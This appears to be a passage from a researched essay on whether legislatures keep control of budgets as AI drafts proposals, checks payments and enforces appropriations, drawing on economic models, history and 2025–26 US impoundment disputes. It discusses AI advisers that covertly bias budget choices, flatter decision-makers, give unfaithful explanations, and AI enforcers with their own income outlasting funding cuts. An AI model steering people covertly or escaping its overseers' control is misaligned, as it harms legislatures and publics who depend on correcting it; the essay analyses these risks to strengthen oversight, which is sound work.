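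This is good evidence that people can still stop AI systems, but much weaker evidence that they will be able to bear the consequences of stopping them later. A town that owns its only power station can switch it off at any time, but it almost never will, and the station's manager knows this when asking for a bigger budget. An AI system would be in the same position if it did so much of the work that turning it off would hurt the public more than putting up with it, even if it didn't control its own chips or resist being turned off.

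Mutual dependence helps the funder most when the other side has more to lose. In June 2026, Anthropic was losing business every day it was offline, so it had reason to add safeguards quickly. Companies will remain vulnerable in this way as long as they need customers and licences. An AI enforcer that a government runs for itself has no sales to lose. Threatening to cut its funding puts pressure on it only if the system, or the officials responsible for it, would make concessions to keep the money. If they wouldn't, the legislature can still switch the system off, but it can't use the threat to bargain for better behaviour.

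## Who decides when AI prepares the budget?

In the agenda-setter model, voters know what they are voting on, and the proposer gets its way because the alternative is worse. Legislators know much less. By the time they vote, officials have forecast the revenue, estimated what each programme will cost, turned down many requests for money and written up the rest. A legislature that could refuse a budget without much harm may still pass one it wouldn't have wanted, because it doesn't know what the officials left out. If AI does this work, legislators will depend on it as they now depend on officials.

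### What finance ministries use AI for

So far, finance ministries use AI mostly to make predictions and automate routine work. The OECD's *AI in public financial management* says they are cautious about systems that recommend decisions, and that wide use of such systems could change the roles of ministries and the bodies that oversee them. In 2022 South Korea introduced dBrain+, which combines data from 63 systems at 46 institutions, including the tax service and the central bank, and uses AI to look for financial risks. France's tax agency tested a system that predicts which municipalities will have financial trouble. It flagged about 40 percent of the 2,500 municipalities in the test, and an older algorithm had missed roughly one in six of those.

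Israel's finance ministry uses an automated system to compare several ways of forecasting tax revenue, according to *How Israel's Ministry of Finance transformed tax revenue forecasting with AI*, by AWS, which helped build the system. Forecasting is technical work, but it determines how much legislators think they can spend. The ministry collects about $160 billion in taxes a year, so a 2 percent error in the forecast would be about $3.2 billion. A parliament that relied on that forecast would either promise money it didn't have or fail to spend money it did have.

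Russia plans to use AI more widely in preparing its budget. The newspaper Ведомости reports in *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (2026) that the government's budget policy for 2027–2029 includes AI models for forecasting federal revenue. According to Век's *Силуанов обсудил со Сбером и Яндексом внедрение ИИ в работу Минфина* (2026), finance minister Anton Siluanov wants the ministry to use AI fully in its main activities by the next budget cycle, partly for second opinions. In *От тестов к практике*, Голубничая (2026) reports an academic's description of three pilot projects. In one, an AI agent checks ministries' spending bids first and leaves unusual cases to an official. Another forecasts revenue, and the third compares requests for extra money with existing programmes to find duplicates. The first could affect the budget most, because an official may never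 look closely at a bid the agent treated as routine.

Australia's Department of Finance (2026) listed 34 active uses of AI at the end of May 2026. They include identifying fiscal risks, reviewing the costs of capital works and, since March, reviewing and drafting budget proposals. An official, usually a senior executive, is accountable for each use. That makes it clear whom to blame for a bad proposal, but the official may still sign a draft without checking it.

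Poorer countries are making similar plans. Mozambique's new public finance strategy provides for AI, as Whitehead reports in *Mozambique to Bring AI Into Public Finance Management Under 2026–2035 Strategy* (2026). There is little public evidence on how well any of these systems work. The OECD calls the existing assessments anecdotal, partly because many projects are still pilots.

### Why an uninformed decision-maker says yes

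*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how a person with the right to decide can lose control to a better-informed subordinate. Aghion and Tirole were thinking mainly of companies, but their model also fits a legislature that has an AI system prepare its budget.

A principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who advises, face several projects that look the same until someone investigates them. At least one would turn out very badly, so neither wants to choose at random. The principal learns every project's value with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project that is best for itself, which is worth 1. If only the agent is informed, it recommends its own favourite, which is worth a fraction *α* to the principal on average. The principal accepts, because *α* is better than nothing and choosing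 at random could be much worse. If neither is informed, no project is chosen.

The agent therefore decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, and the principal's expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of investigating, is

$$E+(1-E)\,e\,\alpha$$

AI could raise *e* because it can examine far more options than officials. It could also lower *E* if people see that its proposals are good and stop studying the subject themselves. The numbers below are invented to show what happens when both change.

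| Arrangement | *E* | *e* | *α* | Cases the agent decides | Benefit to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials advise and legislators often check | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 28% | 0.85 |
| AI advises and legislators rarely check | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 94% | 0.90 |
| The same, but the AI's aims differ more from theirs | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 94% | 0.52 |

Moving from the first arrangement to the second gives the legislators better results, even though they now decide only 5 percent of cases for themselves. This is partly because somebody almost always finds a worthwhile project, whereas officials and legislators together found none 12 percent of the time. With these probabilities, the legislators gain from the change as long as *α* is above about 0.83. Davidson's claim that people can gain by delegating to AI and Kulveit and colleagues' claim that they lose control by doing so are both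 true in the second row.

The third row looks like the main danger, but legislators who knew their AI was this badly aligned with them would check more than that row shows. The principal gains 1 − *eα* by being informed rather than relying on the agent. This gain is 0.37 in the first row and only 0.11 in the second, so it makes sense for people to check less as AI becomes more capable. In the third row it is about 0.5, so if checking took no more effort than before, legislators who knew *α* had fallen to 0.5 would check even more often than they did with human officials.

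Aghion and Tirole assume that the principal knows *α*, but legislators may not. They would have to judge it from experience. If the AI served them well for ten years, they might have stopped checking by the time its aims changed.

Even a few checks could reveal a large change. Suppose *α* is simply the probability that the AI's favourite project is also the legislators' favourite. If they investigate 50 of every 1,000 decisions, they will disagree with the AI about 5 times when *α* is 0.9 and about 25 times when it is 0.5. This works only if they choose the cases at random and investigate them without relying on the same AI. It works better for thousands of small grants than for the very large choices in a budget, which are too few to sample.

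A legislature has further reasons to check too little. Aghion and Tirole point out that each principal gains less from intervening when several share the benefit. A member of a 600-seat parliament who spends a month studying one ministry's figures does all of that work but shares the benefit with 599 others. Deadlines make this worse. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and then usually have to approve it. Members who first see a budget a few weeks before the vote are in much the same position.

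In a company, a manager also has a good reason to leave subordinates alone, because they have less incentive to look for good projects if they expect the manager to overrule them. An AI system will presumably keep preparing options however often people reject them, so legislators would lose less by supervising it closely.

An agent with aims of its own may not want the principal to be well informed. Suppose the agent gets a share *β* of its best outcome when the principal chooses. The agent then benefits from passing on what it knows only if *β* is greater than *e*. For an agent that is informed 99 percent of the time (*e* = 0.99), *β* would have to exceed 0.99. The better the agent is at finding good projects, the less it gains by helping the principal find them. This wouldn't apply to an AI system whose only aim was to serve the legislature. But it could apply to a ministry that used AI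 to argue for its own programmes, even if the AI did exactly what the ministry wanted.

A principal who can't identify the best project may still be able to avoid the worst ones. In a variant of the model, an uninformed principal refuses to approve anything until the agent proves that the project will do no harm. This works only if the principal can easily verify the evidence. If checking it takes as much work as preparing the proposal, the principal again has to trust the agent.

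### The Chancellor Trap

Niu (2026) builds the argument of *The Chancellor Trap* around a "verification gap", in which a ruler finds it much easier to approve a polished draft than to reconstruct the records behind it. Power then moves to whoever selects the records and writes the drafts, although the ruler still signs everything. Niu expects AI to widen the gap, because it writes fluently even when it is wrong, and because an official who checks a draft properly has to do the work the AI was supposed to save.

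Niu's examples come from imperial China, and the Ming dynasty example is the closest to modern budgeting. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself. No emperor could read everything the provinces sent, so secretaries began attaching a suggested reply to each document. The emperor could approve the suggestion in red ink or write something else. According to the dynasty's official history, which Niu quotes, emperors approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Abolishing the post had not reduced the work, so much of the minister's power passed to the secretaries.

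Tang emperors lost control of the order in which they received information. After the An Lushan Rebellion, they used palace eunuchs to carry military orders because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others, and eventually became more powerful than the chancellor. As Niu points out, they could influence a decision without falsifying anything. A famine report couldn't affect a military campaign that the emperor had already approved. An AI system that ranks spending bids could similarly influence a minister who has time to read only the first twenty.

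The remaining case is less convincing. Near the end of the Qin dynasty, the minister Zhao Gao showed the emperor a deer, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer. Niu compares this with chatbots that learned in training to agree with their users. But the Qin officials lied because they feared Zhao Gao, whereas a chatbot that agrees too readily is flattering the person in charge. A flattering AI may lead a finance minister to make worse decisions, but the minister still makes them.

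These cases show how a drafter can take over from a ruler who keeps every formal power. Niu chose them for that purpose, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

Niu also tested whether digital administration absorbs failures before the public hears of them, using data from ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. If it does, a country should have fewer publicly recorded AI failures as its administration becomes more digital. Niu compared each country with itself over time, using a United Nations index of online public services and the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported failures. When a country's score rose by 0.1 on the index's 0-to-1 scale, the chance that the database contained any incident there in the following year fell by about 10 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise and comes from only 80 observations. A second method gave a statistically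 clearer result but could use only six of the countries. Online services had no measurable effect on the number of incidents per head.

A lack of recorded failures could mean that governments were hiding them or preventing them. Niu accepts that the data can't show which. A legislature has the same problem, because a ministry that conceals its mistakes can look the same from outside as one that makes none. The test is also limited as an account of budgeting, because the index measures services such as online tax filing, not AI that drafts documents, and the database includes failures by private companies. The Ming secretaries are better evidence for Niu's argument than the statistics are.

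### Can AI advice change how people divide a budget?

An AI adviser may not have ambitions, as the Chinese emperors' advisers did, but it can still influence a budget if its advice consistently leans one way and people follow it. Several experiments have tested whether people follow such advice.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide its remaining funds among four services. Each participant submitted a first allocation to a chatbot, discussed it in at least three messages and made a final allocation. The researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to take a liberal or a conservative line, but did not tell the participants. People moved money towards the chatbot's side even when it was not their own. The table gives the average change in percentage points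 of the budget.

| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The changes in education spending clearly differed from those among people who had talked to a neutral chatbot, though some smaller changes did not. Just over half of the people who talked to a biased chatbot noticed the bias, but they seem to have been swayed about as much as those who didn't. The biased chatbots used roughly the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one and differed mainly in emphasis. For example, the conservative one talked more about citizens' safety. A budget briefing could also be biased through emphasis without containing false statements, so checking its facts would not reveal the bias.

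These results probably overstate the influence that AI would have on a legislator. The city was imaginary, the participants had no stake in the outcome, and Fisher and colleagues measured the effect immediately after the conversation. A member of parliament has a party, constituents and usually firmer opinions about spending. On the other hand, the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model far weaker than today's, and the average conversation had only about five exchanges.

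An experiment with real money found no such influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed what people did with the money. Perhaps people know what they want to do with their own money and are easier to sway about an imaginary city's. Legislators make real decisions but mostly spend other people's money, so neither experiment matches their situation well.

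*Directional AI Advice* (2026) studied doctors' decisions in a month-long trial that covered more than 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China. Researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The chatbot's advice tended to lean in particular directions, and the doctors' decisions moved the same way, although the patients, not the doctors, had received the advice. Spending on medicines fell and spending on tests rose slightly, so the total stayed the same. A legislature that sets totals and leaves the details to others could miss a similar shift within its budget.

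In the experiments in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, but were more likely to follow the advice when it matched ethnic stereotypes. These results suggest that legislators with independent evidence would use it against a bad AI proposal, but that they would be least critical of AI when it confirmed what they already believed.

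Warnings may also help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), reading a short general warning beforehand helped protect people against an AI system that was trying to change their minds. Fisher and colleagues, by contrast, found that noticing bias made no difference, but they had only a small number of people to compare, and those who noticed may have differed from the rest in other ways. The newer experiments assigned the warning at random, so they are better evidence that being on guard helps.

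An AI system's budget advice can lean one way without anyone instructing it to. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, six times for each country. Pensions and services for older people take 40 to 45 percent of actual social spending. The models gave them an average of 15 percent in Spain and 14 percent in Germany, and gave housing about four times its actual share. Of Spain's $390 billion social budget, older people would get roughly $60 billion instead of at least $156 billion.

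Part of this gap comes from the design of the task. The prompt described Spain's housing crisis and youth unemployment but didn't tell the models what pensions the government had already promised. The twelve areas also included education, justice and the environment, which the actual spending figures largely leave out, so some money had to come from other areas. Any parliament would notice a proposal to cut pensions by more than half, but a shift of 1 or 2 percent a year would be much harder to spot.

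The similarity between the models matters more than the size of the error. All four leaned the same way on pensions and housing, and the American Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek produced the most similar allocations. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, but if today's models still share a bias, a finance minister who consults a second model may get the same mistake again and take it for confirmation.

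### AI that works for the legislature

At present, a small committee staff has to examine the work of an entire finance ministry. Legislators could check that work better with their own AI analysts, which would raise *E* in Aghion and Tirole's model. Suppose the AI that prepares the budget is informed 99 percent of the time but has an *α* of only 0.5. If legislators' own analysts keep them informed in 80 percent of cases, the budget AI makes only about 20 percent of the decisions, and the legislators' benefit is 0.90. They would get the same benefit from a well-aligned system that they hardly ever check, but here they use AI heavily and still make most of the decisions themselves.

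This calculation assumes that the analysts lead legislators to the choice that is best for them. If the analysts have the same bias as the system that prepared the budget, so that the choices they recommend are also worth only 0.5, the benefit falls back to 0.50. An adviser's judgments therefore have to be independent, not just its funding. The results for Spain and Germany suggest that buying a model from a different company, or even a different country, may not be enough.

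Some checks depend much less on the adviser's judgment. Brazil's treasury uses AI to sort the spending of state and local governments into international categories. The OECD reports that this cut the work from 1,000 hours to 8, with more than 97 percent accuracy, and allowed the treasury to publish what each level of government spends on each function. A legislator can use these figures to ask why one state spends twice as much as another on the same service, and can have someone check a sample of the classifications by hand.

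Forecasts are harder to check, because the most accurate AI models are often the hardest to explain. The OECD describes this trade-off and reports that some governments have preferred simpler systems because of it. Sweden's financial management authority has built a forecasting tool that avoids much of the trade-off. It predicts GDP better than the official forecasts did before the pandemic, and it shows how much each variable contributed to the prediction. Researchers and the public can use it too, so an opposition party could change an assumption and see how the forecast changes.

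Officials may prefer AI that checks figures to AI that writes. In *AI-Driven Decision Support for Public Budgeting* (2026), researchers worked with people involved in budgeting to explore several tools, including language models and software that looks for anomalies in the figures. The anomaly detection got the best response, and the researchers built a prototype. Their main difficulties were getting the data and connecting the tool to existing systems.

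An AI adviser that reads bills well is not necessarily good at challenging them. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested several models on bills from the Romanian Senate and scored their analyses against the official memoranda explaining the bills. This is a sensible test of whether a model understands Romanian legislation, but a model could score well by reproducing the official reasoning, and a legislator who wants to check a government needs to know what the memorandum left out. The paper also points out that politicians have trouble choosing among competing models because they often can't tell which would serve them best.

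A legislature's greatest obstacle is probably getting the data. South Korea's finance ministry can analyse information from 46 institutions in real time, while many parliaments see little more than the finished budget and its supporting documents. Even a capable parliamentary AI can't reconsider a spending bid that a ministry's system rejected months earlier unless the ministry has kept a record of the bid and has to hand it over.

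## Does the money go where the vote sent it?

A legislature can get good advice, pass the budget it wants and still not get the spending it voted for, because someone else releases the money. The United States has fought over this since 2025. People, not AI, withheld the money, so the dispute shows how much an executive can already change after a vote.

### Impoundment and the 1974 Act

GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* defines an impoundment as any delay or withholding of enacted funds by the president or another executive official, whether "through action or inaction". An agency can therefore impound money by failing to award its grants. Congress passed the Act in 1974, after Richard Nixon refused to spend funds it had approved.

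The Act lets a president hold money back in two ways. A deferral postpones spending within the fiscal year, and is lawful only to provide for contingencies, to save money through efficiency or changed requirements, or where another statute allows it. In a rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel the money and may withhold it for 45 days. The president may do this because of disagreement with the policy, but must release the money if Congress doesn't pass a bill in that time.

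The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also has a routine way to hold money back. Agencies may not spend an appropriation until OMB has "apportioned" it, and officials who exceed the apportioned amount risk criminal penalties. In *The Crisis of Appropriations Law*, Bagenstos, a law professor who was OMB's general counsel under President Biden, traces this step to 1905, when agencies kept using up their money early and asking Congress for more. The step was designed to prevent overspending, but OMB has since used it to stop agencies from spending money that Congress wanted spent.

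### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

On the first day of his second term, Donald Trump ordered agencies to pause foreign aid and spending under two large climate and infrastructure laws. A week later, the Office of Management and Budget sent agencies a memo telling them to pause all federal financial assistance. It withdrew the memo the next day, but the White House said the freeze continued. Two courts blocked the freeze, but agencies went on cancelling grants.

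GAO, Congress's auditor, then found a series of illegal impoundments, which Bagenstos lists. The Institute of Museum and Library Services had cut its spending to about 19 percent of its appropriation. The National Institutes of Health had terminated more than 1,800 research grants and slowed new ones. GAO made similar findings about preschool programmes, vehicle chargers and emergency food and shelter. OMB's leaders told agencies to disregard these findings, arguing that GAO belongs to the legislature and can't bind the executive. OMB's director, Russell Vought, also considers the 1974 Act unconstitutional.

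The most direct challenge to Congress was the pocket rescission, the late cancellation request that Price criticised in his Stanford lecture. The one he described, in August 2025, covered $4.9 billion of foreign aid and was the first in nearly fifty years, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026). A district judge ordered the government to spend the money, but the Supreme Court suspended the order. The justices thought the government had made a strong enough case for that early stage that the 1974 Act ruled out this kind of lawsuit. They did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal.

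Trump withheld funds again on September 25, 2026, with five days of the fiscal year left and the House away until after the November election. This time the funds were domestic, mostly for services to refugees and unaccompanied migrant children. Four days later, in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, GAO repeated its view that a president may not hold funds past their expiry date. Scholtes, Dumay and Cheney (2026), in *Barrage of lawsuits targets Trump’s funding cancellation*, put the sum at $810 million and reported that six states had sued. In the last hours of the fiscal year, a judge temporarily stopped $56 million of it, about 7 percent, from expiring.

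The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, from a think tank critical of the administration, notes that no court has upheld a pocket rescission on its merits. In a separate dispute, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in September 2026 that the previous year's attempt to halt funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was unlawful, and that two other judges had reached similar decisions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is still trying to cancel climate grants from a $20 billion programme. *EPA climate grants* (Johansson, 2026) explains that a court order protects the grants from termination, but the recipients still can't spend the money because a separate agreement keeps it frozen.

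| Money | What the executive did | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| $4.9 billion of foreign aid | Pocket rescission, August 2025 | The Supreme Court let it withhold $4 billion without ruling on the tactic |
| $810 million for domestic programmes | Pocket rescission, September 2026 | Lawsuits pending in October; $56 million temporarily protected |
| $20 billion climate grant programme | Tried to cancel the grants | Money frozen; on December 3 the Supreme Court had not yet decided whether to hear the case |
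| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Tried to halt its funding in 2025 | Three judges have ruled against the government |
| More than $5 billion for schools | Withheld it in June 2025 | Released in July 2025 after lawsuits and pressure from both parties |

### Why courts have been a weak remedy

Whoever holds the money benefits from delay. The Supreme Court has increasingly suggested that people who lose grants must seek damages in the Court of Federal Claims, where payment may arrive years after a laboratory has closed. With a pocket rescission, the executive only has to keep the case going until the funds expire.

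Bagenstos gives further reasons to doubt that judges can protect Congress's spending power. Many spending decisions harm the public in general, so nobody has the individual injury needed to sue. Judges also look for a distinct illegal act, and it is hard to say when dismissing an agency's staff becomes a refusal to spend its appropriation. The administration cut the Department of Education's workforce by about half, and even if that was an impoundment, it is unclear whether a cut of 25 or 10 percent would have been one. Bagenstos also expects little help from a federal judiciary that generally favours strong presidential power.

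He thinks Congress is more to blame than the courts. American appropriations law developed on the assumption that Congress would use the next budget to punish any agency that ignored it. Congress could have funded the government for only a couple of months at a time, cut the salaries of the officials responsible to $1, or made money for immigration detention conditional on spending the money for medical research, but it did none of these. Democrats forced the 2025 shutdown over health insurance, and the spending laws of February 2026 contained more detailed instructions but no penalty for ignoring them.

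Bagenstos served in a Democratic administration, but his explanation doesn't depend on his view of Trump. Members of the president's party have little reason to defend Congress against their own leader, and the opposition would rather campaign on health costs. Audits achieve little without a credible threat, as Cox argued about the Crown. Congress has had accurate reports and the legal power to punish, but has mostly not used that power.

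### A payment system that can refuse

Software might enforce an appropriation when neither judges nor legislators will. Separate federal statutes enforce an appropriation's limits on amount, period and purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service. A computer can check the amount and the period with simple arithmetic. If Congress has granted a sum *A* for the period from *t*₀ to *t*₁, and the agency has already committed *S*, a new commitment *p* made at time *t* goes through only if

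$$S+p\le A\quad\text{and}\quad t_0\le t\le t_1$$

This would constrain officials more than present law, which relies mostly on the threat of punishment afterwards. An official can't make a payment that the system won't send, so enforcement wouldn't depend on a prosecutor bringing a case. The check has to happen when an agency signs a contract. If it happened only when the bill arrived, an agency could again create a coercive deficiency, in which suppliers have already done the work and Congress feels obliged to pay them.

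Purpose is much harder to check. In 1924 officials in Nome, Alaska, wanted to repair the town's jail but had run out of the court fines and fees that paid for Alaskan jails. Congress had also voted money for repairing "United States jails", which included Nome's. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, refused to let Nome use it because he thought the separate provision for Alaska meant Congress didn't want the general fund used there. A system that matched each payment to the words of a statute would have approved the repair.

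Larger sums can depend on equally fine points. In 2019 Congress gave Trump $1.375 billion for a border wall after he had asked for $5.7 billion. On the day he signed the bill, he announced that he had found up to $8.1 billion for the wall. Some of it came through a power to move defence money to meet "unforeseen military requirements", provided Congress had not denied funding for them. GAO decided that this transfer was lawful, but a federal appeals court disagreed. The Supreme Court later vacated the appeals court's ruling because President Biden had ended the transfers. Before a payment system could allow or refuse such a transfer, someone would have to define "unforeseen", and that person would have more influence over the wall than most members of Congress.

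A system that only refuses payments also does nothing about impoundment, the withholding of money that Congress has appropriated. To prevent that, the system would have to release funds by default. Bagenstos suggests that Congress take apportionment away from OMB and make a quarter of each annual appropriation available every quarter, which would be easy to automate. But somebody still has to choose the grant recipients and sign the agreements. If AI did that work under criteria set by law, a president could no longer stop a programme by dismissing its staff. But he might be able to stop it by having one line of the AI's instructions changed, which far fewer people would notice.

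### Who can change the system

In early 2025, the US Treasury had a dispute over this sort of control. Its Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes more than a billion payments a year, worth over $5 trillion. Traditionally, the agency that owes the money certifies that a payment is proper, and the bureau sends it. In January, Trump appointees wanted to use the payment system to hold up foreign aid. David Lebryk, the department's most senior career official, replied that he didn't believe the Treasury had legal authority to stop a payment an agency had certified, according to emails reported by *The New York Times*. The department put him on leave, and he retired.

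Days later, an engineer linked to DOGE, the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, gained access to the payment systems and some of their source code. He was supposed to have read-only access, but Treasury officials later told a court that they had briefly given him permission to edit one of the databases by mistake, and had found no sign that he used it. A federal judge restricted the team's access in February and relaxed the restrictions in the spring, once Treasury had shown that staff had been trained and vetted.

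The episode shows how little protection the bureau's traditional role had, though it is not evidence that anyone secretly rewrote federal payments. The appointees got past Lebryk, the official who objected, within days. If the safeguard had been a rule written into software, whoever held the administrator's password would have faced the same pressure. Lebryk's objection left emails and his departure made the news, whereas a changed setting might have left only an entry in a log that the same people controlled.

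DOGE also drew attention to a real weakness when it announced in February 2025 that a code linking each payment to its budget account had been optional for about $4.7 trillion of payments. It said the Treasury had now made the code compulsory. Agencies keep such links in their own accounts, so a blank field didn't mean that nobody had authorised the payment. But an automatic check against appropriations can't work without the code. DOGE's access alarmed many defenders of Congress, but the requirement it added is one that a stricter, more law-bound payment system would need.

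AI makes the question of access harder than ordinary software does. A conventional program applies the same rule until somebody rewrites it, and an expert can compare the old code with the new, whereas a language model interprets its instructions afresh in each case. An administrator could tell it to flag for further review any grant that seems poorly matched to current priorities. That instruction could delay a whole programme without a single refusal, even though it sounds like ordinary caution. Bagenstos observes that a clever official can almost always find a "programmatic" reason for delay. An AI system could write a different, plausible reason for each of 10,000 applicants.

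### Announcements and working systems

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that it aims to have agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, run half of its government services. That share is a poor measure of who controls spending, because renewing a driving licence and awarding a contract for a power station might each count as one service. It matters more which systems can commit public money, how much they can commit, and who can overrule them.

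Albania went further, at least in name, in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama made Diella, an AI system, minister for public procurement and promised tenders completely free of corruption. Diella was already helping people obtain documents through the government's website, but awarding contracts is a very different job, and the government gave no details at the time of how people would oversee it. That December, the director of the state agency that had developed Diella was put under house arrest in an investigation into suspected tender-rigging. The allegations concern people, not the AI, but they illustrate the problem with Rama's promise. Even though an AI minister can't take a bribe, suppliers would have good reason to bribe the people who configure it.

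The systems known to be working tend to do narrower tasks. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion in fiscal 2024 by identifying cheque fraud faster. Alice, a program at Brazil's federal audit court, reads new public tenders every day and alerts auditors to suspicious ones. In both cases the software mostly flags things that look wrong, and it doesn't decide what the government should buy.

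Automation can do great harm even without modern AI. From the mid-2010s, Australia used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. The scheme assumed that people had earned their annual income in equal amounts each fortnight, which the law did not allow. The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people before abandoning the method. The software did what the department wanted, so it was aligned with its operators but not with the legislature. Officials working by hand could have made the same legal mistake, but probably not so many times before somebody stopped them.

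### What an audit has to reconstruct

To audit a payment made by AI, an auditor must be able to trace it to an appropriation and identify the person or system that committed the money. The auditor also needs the information the system had at the time, the exact model version, its instructions, and a record of everyone who changed those instructions. Refused and delayed payments need the same records, since an impoundment leaves no payment to examine.

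The audited body shouldn't be able to withdraw these records. In 2022 Congress required OMB to publish each apportionment online within two days. OMB took the database down in March 2025, and Vought argued that publication discouraged frank discussion inside the government. A court ordered OMB to restore it. The restored documents showed OMB holding up billions of dollars for housing, education and medical research. But Bagenstos notes signs that OMB had moved some important information into other documents, which the order might not cover.

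An AI's explanation of its decision can't replace records, because a language model can give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Auditors would learn more by restoring the stored version of the AI and running the same case many times with one detail changed. If changing only which party governs the applicant's state changes whether a grant is approved, the system's stated reasons matter much less.

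Auditors will probably need AI themselves to get through so many decisions. How much a clean report then proves depends on how likely the auditor would have been to give one if something had gone wrong. Let *b* be the chance, before the audit, that money was seriously misdirected. Let *m* be the probability of a clean report if it was, and *c* the probability of a clean report if it wasn't. After a clean report, the chance of serious misdirection is

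$$\frac{b\,m}{b\,m+(1-b)\,c}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.95. If an independent auditor would miss the problem a fifth of the time (*m* = 0.2), a clean report lowers the chance of a problem from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent. An auditor that uses the same AI that made the payments may accept a bad payment for the same reason the AI made it. With *m* = 0.9, a clean report lowers the chance only to 9.5 percent, so the legislature learns almost nothing from it.

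Britain's Post Office relied on one accounting system, Horizon, both to keep its records and to check them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local branches, largely because Horizon showed money missing. Many insisted they had taken nothing, and the Post Office used Horizon's own figures as proof against them. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, its supplier, could alter branch accounts remotely. Finding these problems required examining Horizon itself, because checking the accounts against it again could not have revealed them.

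People can do some checks without AI. If 1 percent of payments are improper, people who carefully examine 300 payments chosen at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one improper payment. Sampling could easily miss a single transfer of several billion dollars, but there are few enough transfers that large for people to read every one. An auditor can also find a large impoundment by comparing what Congress voted with what the agency spent. GAO could tell from such a comparison that a body spending 19 percent of its appropriation was not doing what Congress had asked.

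## Can an AI enforcer find resources of its own?

An auditor who compares what a legislature voted with what an agency spent can miss money that the legislature never voted. Such money also makes refusal less effective, as it did when Charles I governed for eleven years on income Parliament hadn't granted. Suppose a body has savings *R*, spends *c* a month and earns *y* a month from other sources. If its funder cuts it off, it can carry on for this many months:

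$$T=\frac{R}{c-y}$$

If *y* is at least as large as *c*, the enforcer can carry on indefinitely. A refusal to fund it is likely to work only if the funder can withstand the consequences for longer than *T*. Several armies, companies and police forces have had their own income, and their funders found it very hard to regain control.

### Armed bodies that collected taxes

Egypt's Mamluks were soldiers whom rulers bought as slaves, trained and freed. The sultan paid them mostly by giving officers the right to collect taxes from particular villages. In 1250 one regiment killed the sultan, and its officers soon took power. Under a land survey completed in 1315, officers and soldiers received the revenue from about 58 percent of Egypt's farmland, and the sultan kept the rest.

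These grants were not hereditary, so a strong sultan could reassign them. The sultan who ordered the survey used it to raise his own share from 4 parts to 10. Weaker sultans couldn't do this because they needed the support of the officers whose income they would have cut. Officers deposed several sons of the sultan who had ordered the survey. Civilians never regained control of the army. The Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, but Mamluk households later won back much of the land revenue. They lost it for good only after Muhammad Ali, the Ottoman governor, had their leaders massacred in 1811.

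In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) compares today's AI companies to the East India Company, a private firm that collected taxes, raised armies and ran courts. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, which had tens of millions of inhabitants. By the early 1800s the company had about 200,000 soldiers and paid them mainly out of Indian taxes, so Parliament could not shrink this army by refusing to fund it.

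Parliament gained some control when the Company ran short of money. In 1772 the Company couldn't pay its debts and asked the government for a loan of £1.4 million. Parliament lent the money and passed a law regulating the Company's government in India. It created a supervisory board in 1784 and used later renewals of the Company's charter to take away its trading monopolies. The Crown took over the Company's territories and army in 1858, after a large part of that army had rebelled. Parliament could do all this because the Company needed a British charter, even though it didn't need British taxes. The people of Bengal, who paid taxes to the Company, had no vote in any of these decisions.

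### Armies with copper mines and cement factories

A secret 1958 law gave Chile's armed forces extra income from a share of the taxes on copper. Augusto Pinochet's military government later changed this to 10 percent of the export sales of Codelco, the state copper company, with a guaranteed minimum. When copper prices were high, this brought in more than $1 billion a year for weapons. The ordinary budget still paid for salaries and running costs.

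Chile's Congress therefore controlled soldiers' pay but had very little say over which weapons the military bought. The weapons budget depended on the price of copper, not on the country's defence needs. Secrecy also made the money easier to steal, and from 2015 Chileans learned of a large fraud involving false invoices paid from the copper fund. Congress repealed the law in 2019, 29 years after the return to democracy, and replaced it with a multi-year fund that it can oversee. Repeal was possible because the money came from mines run by a civilian company, not the army, so a new law could send it elsewhere.

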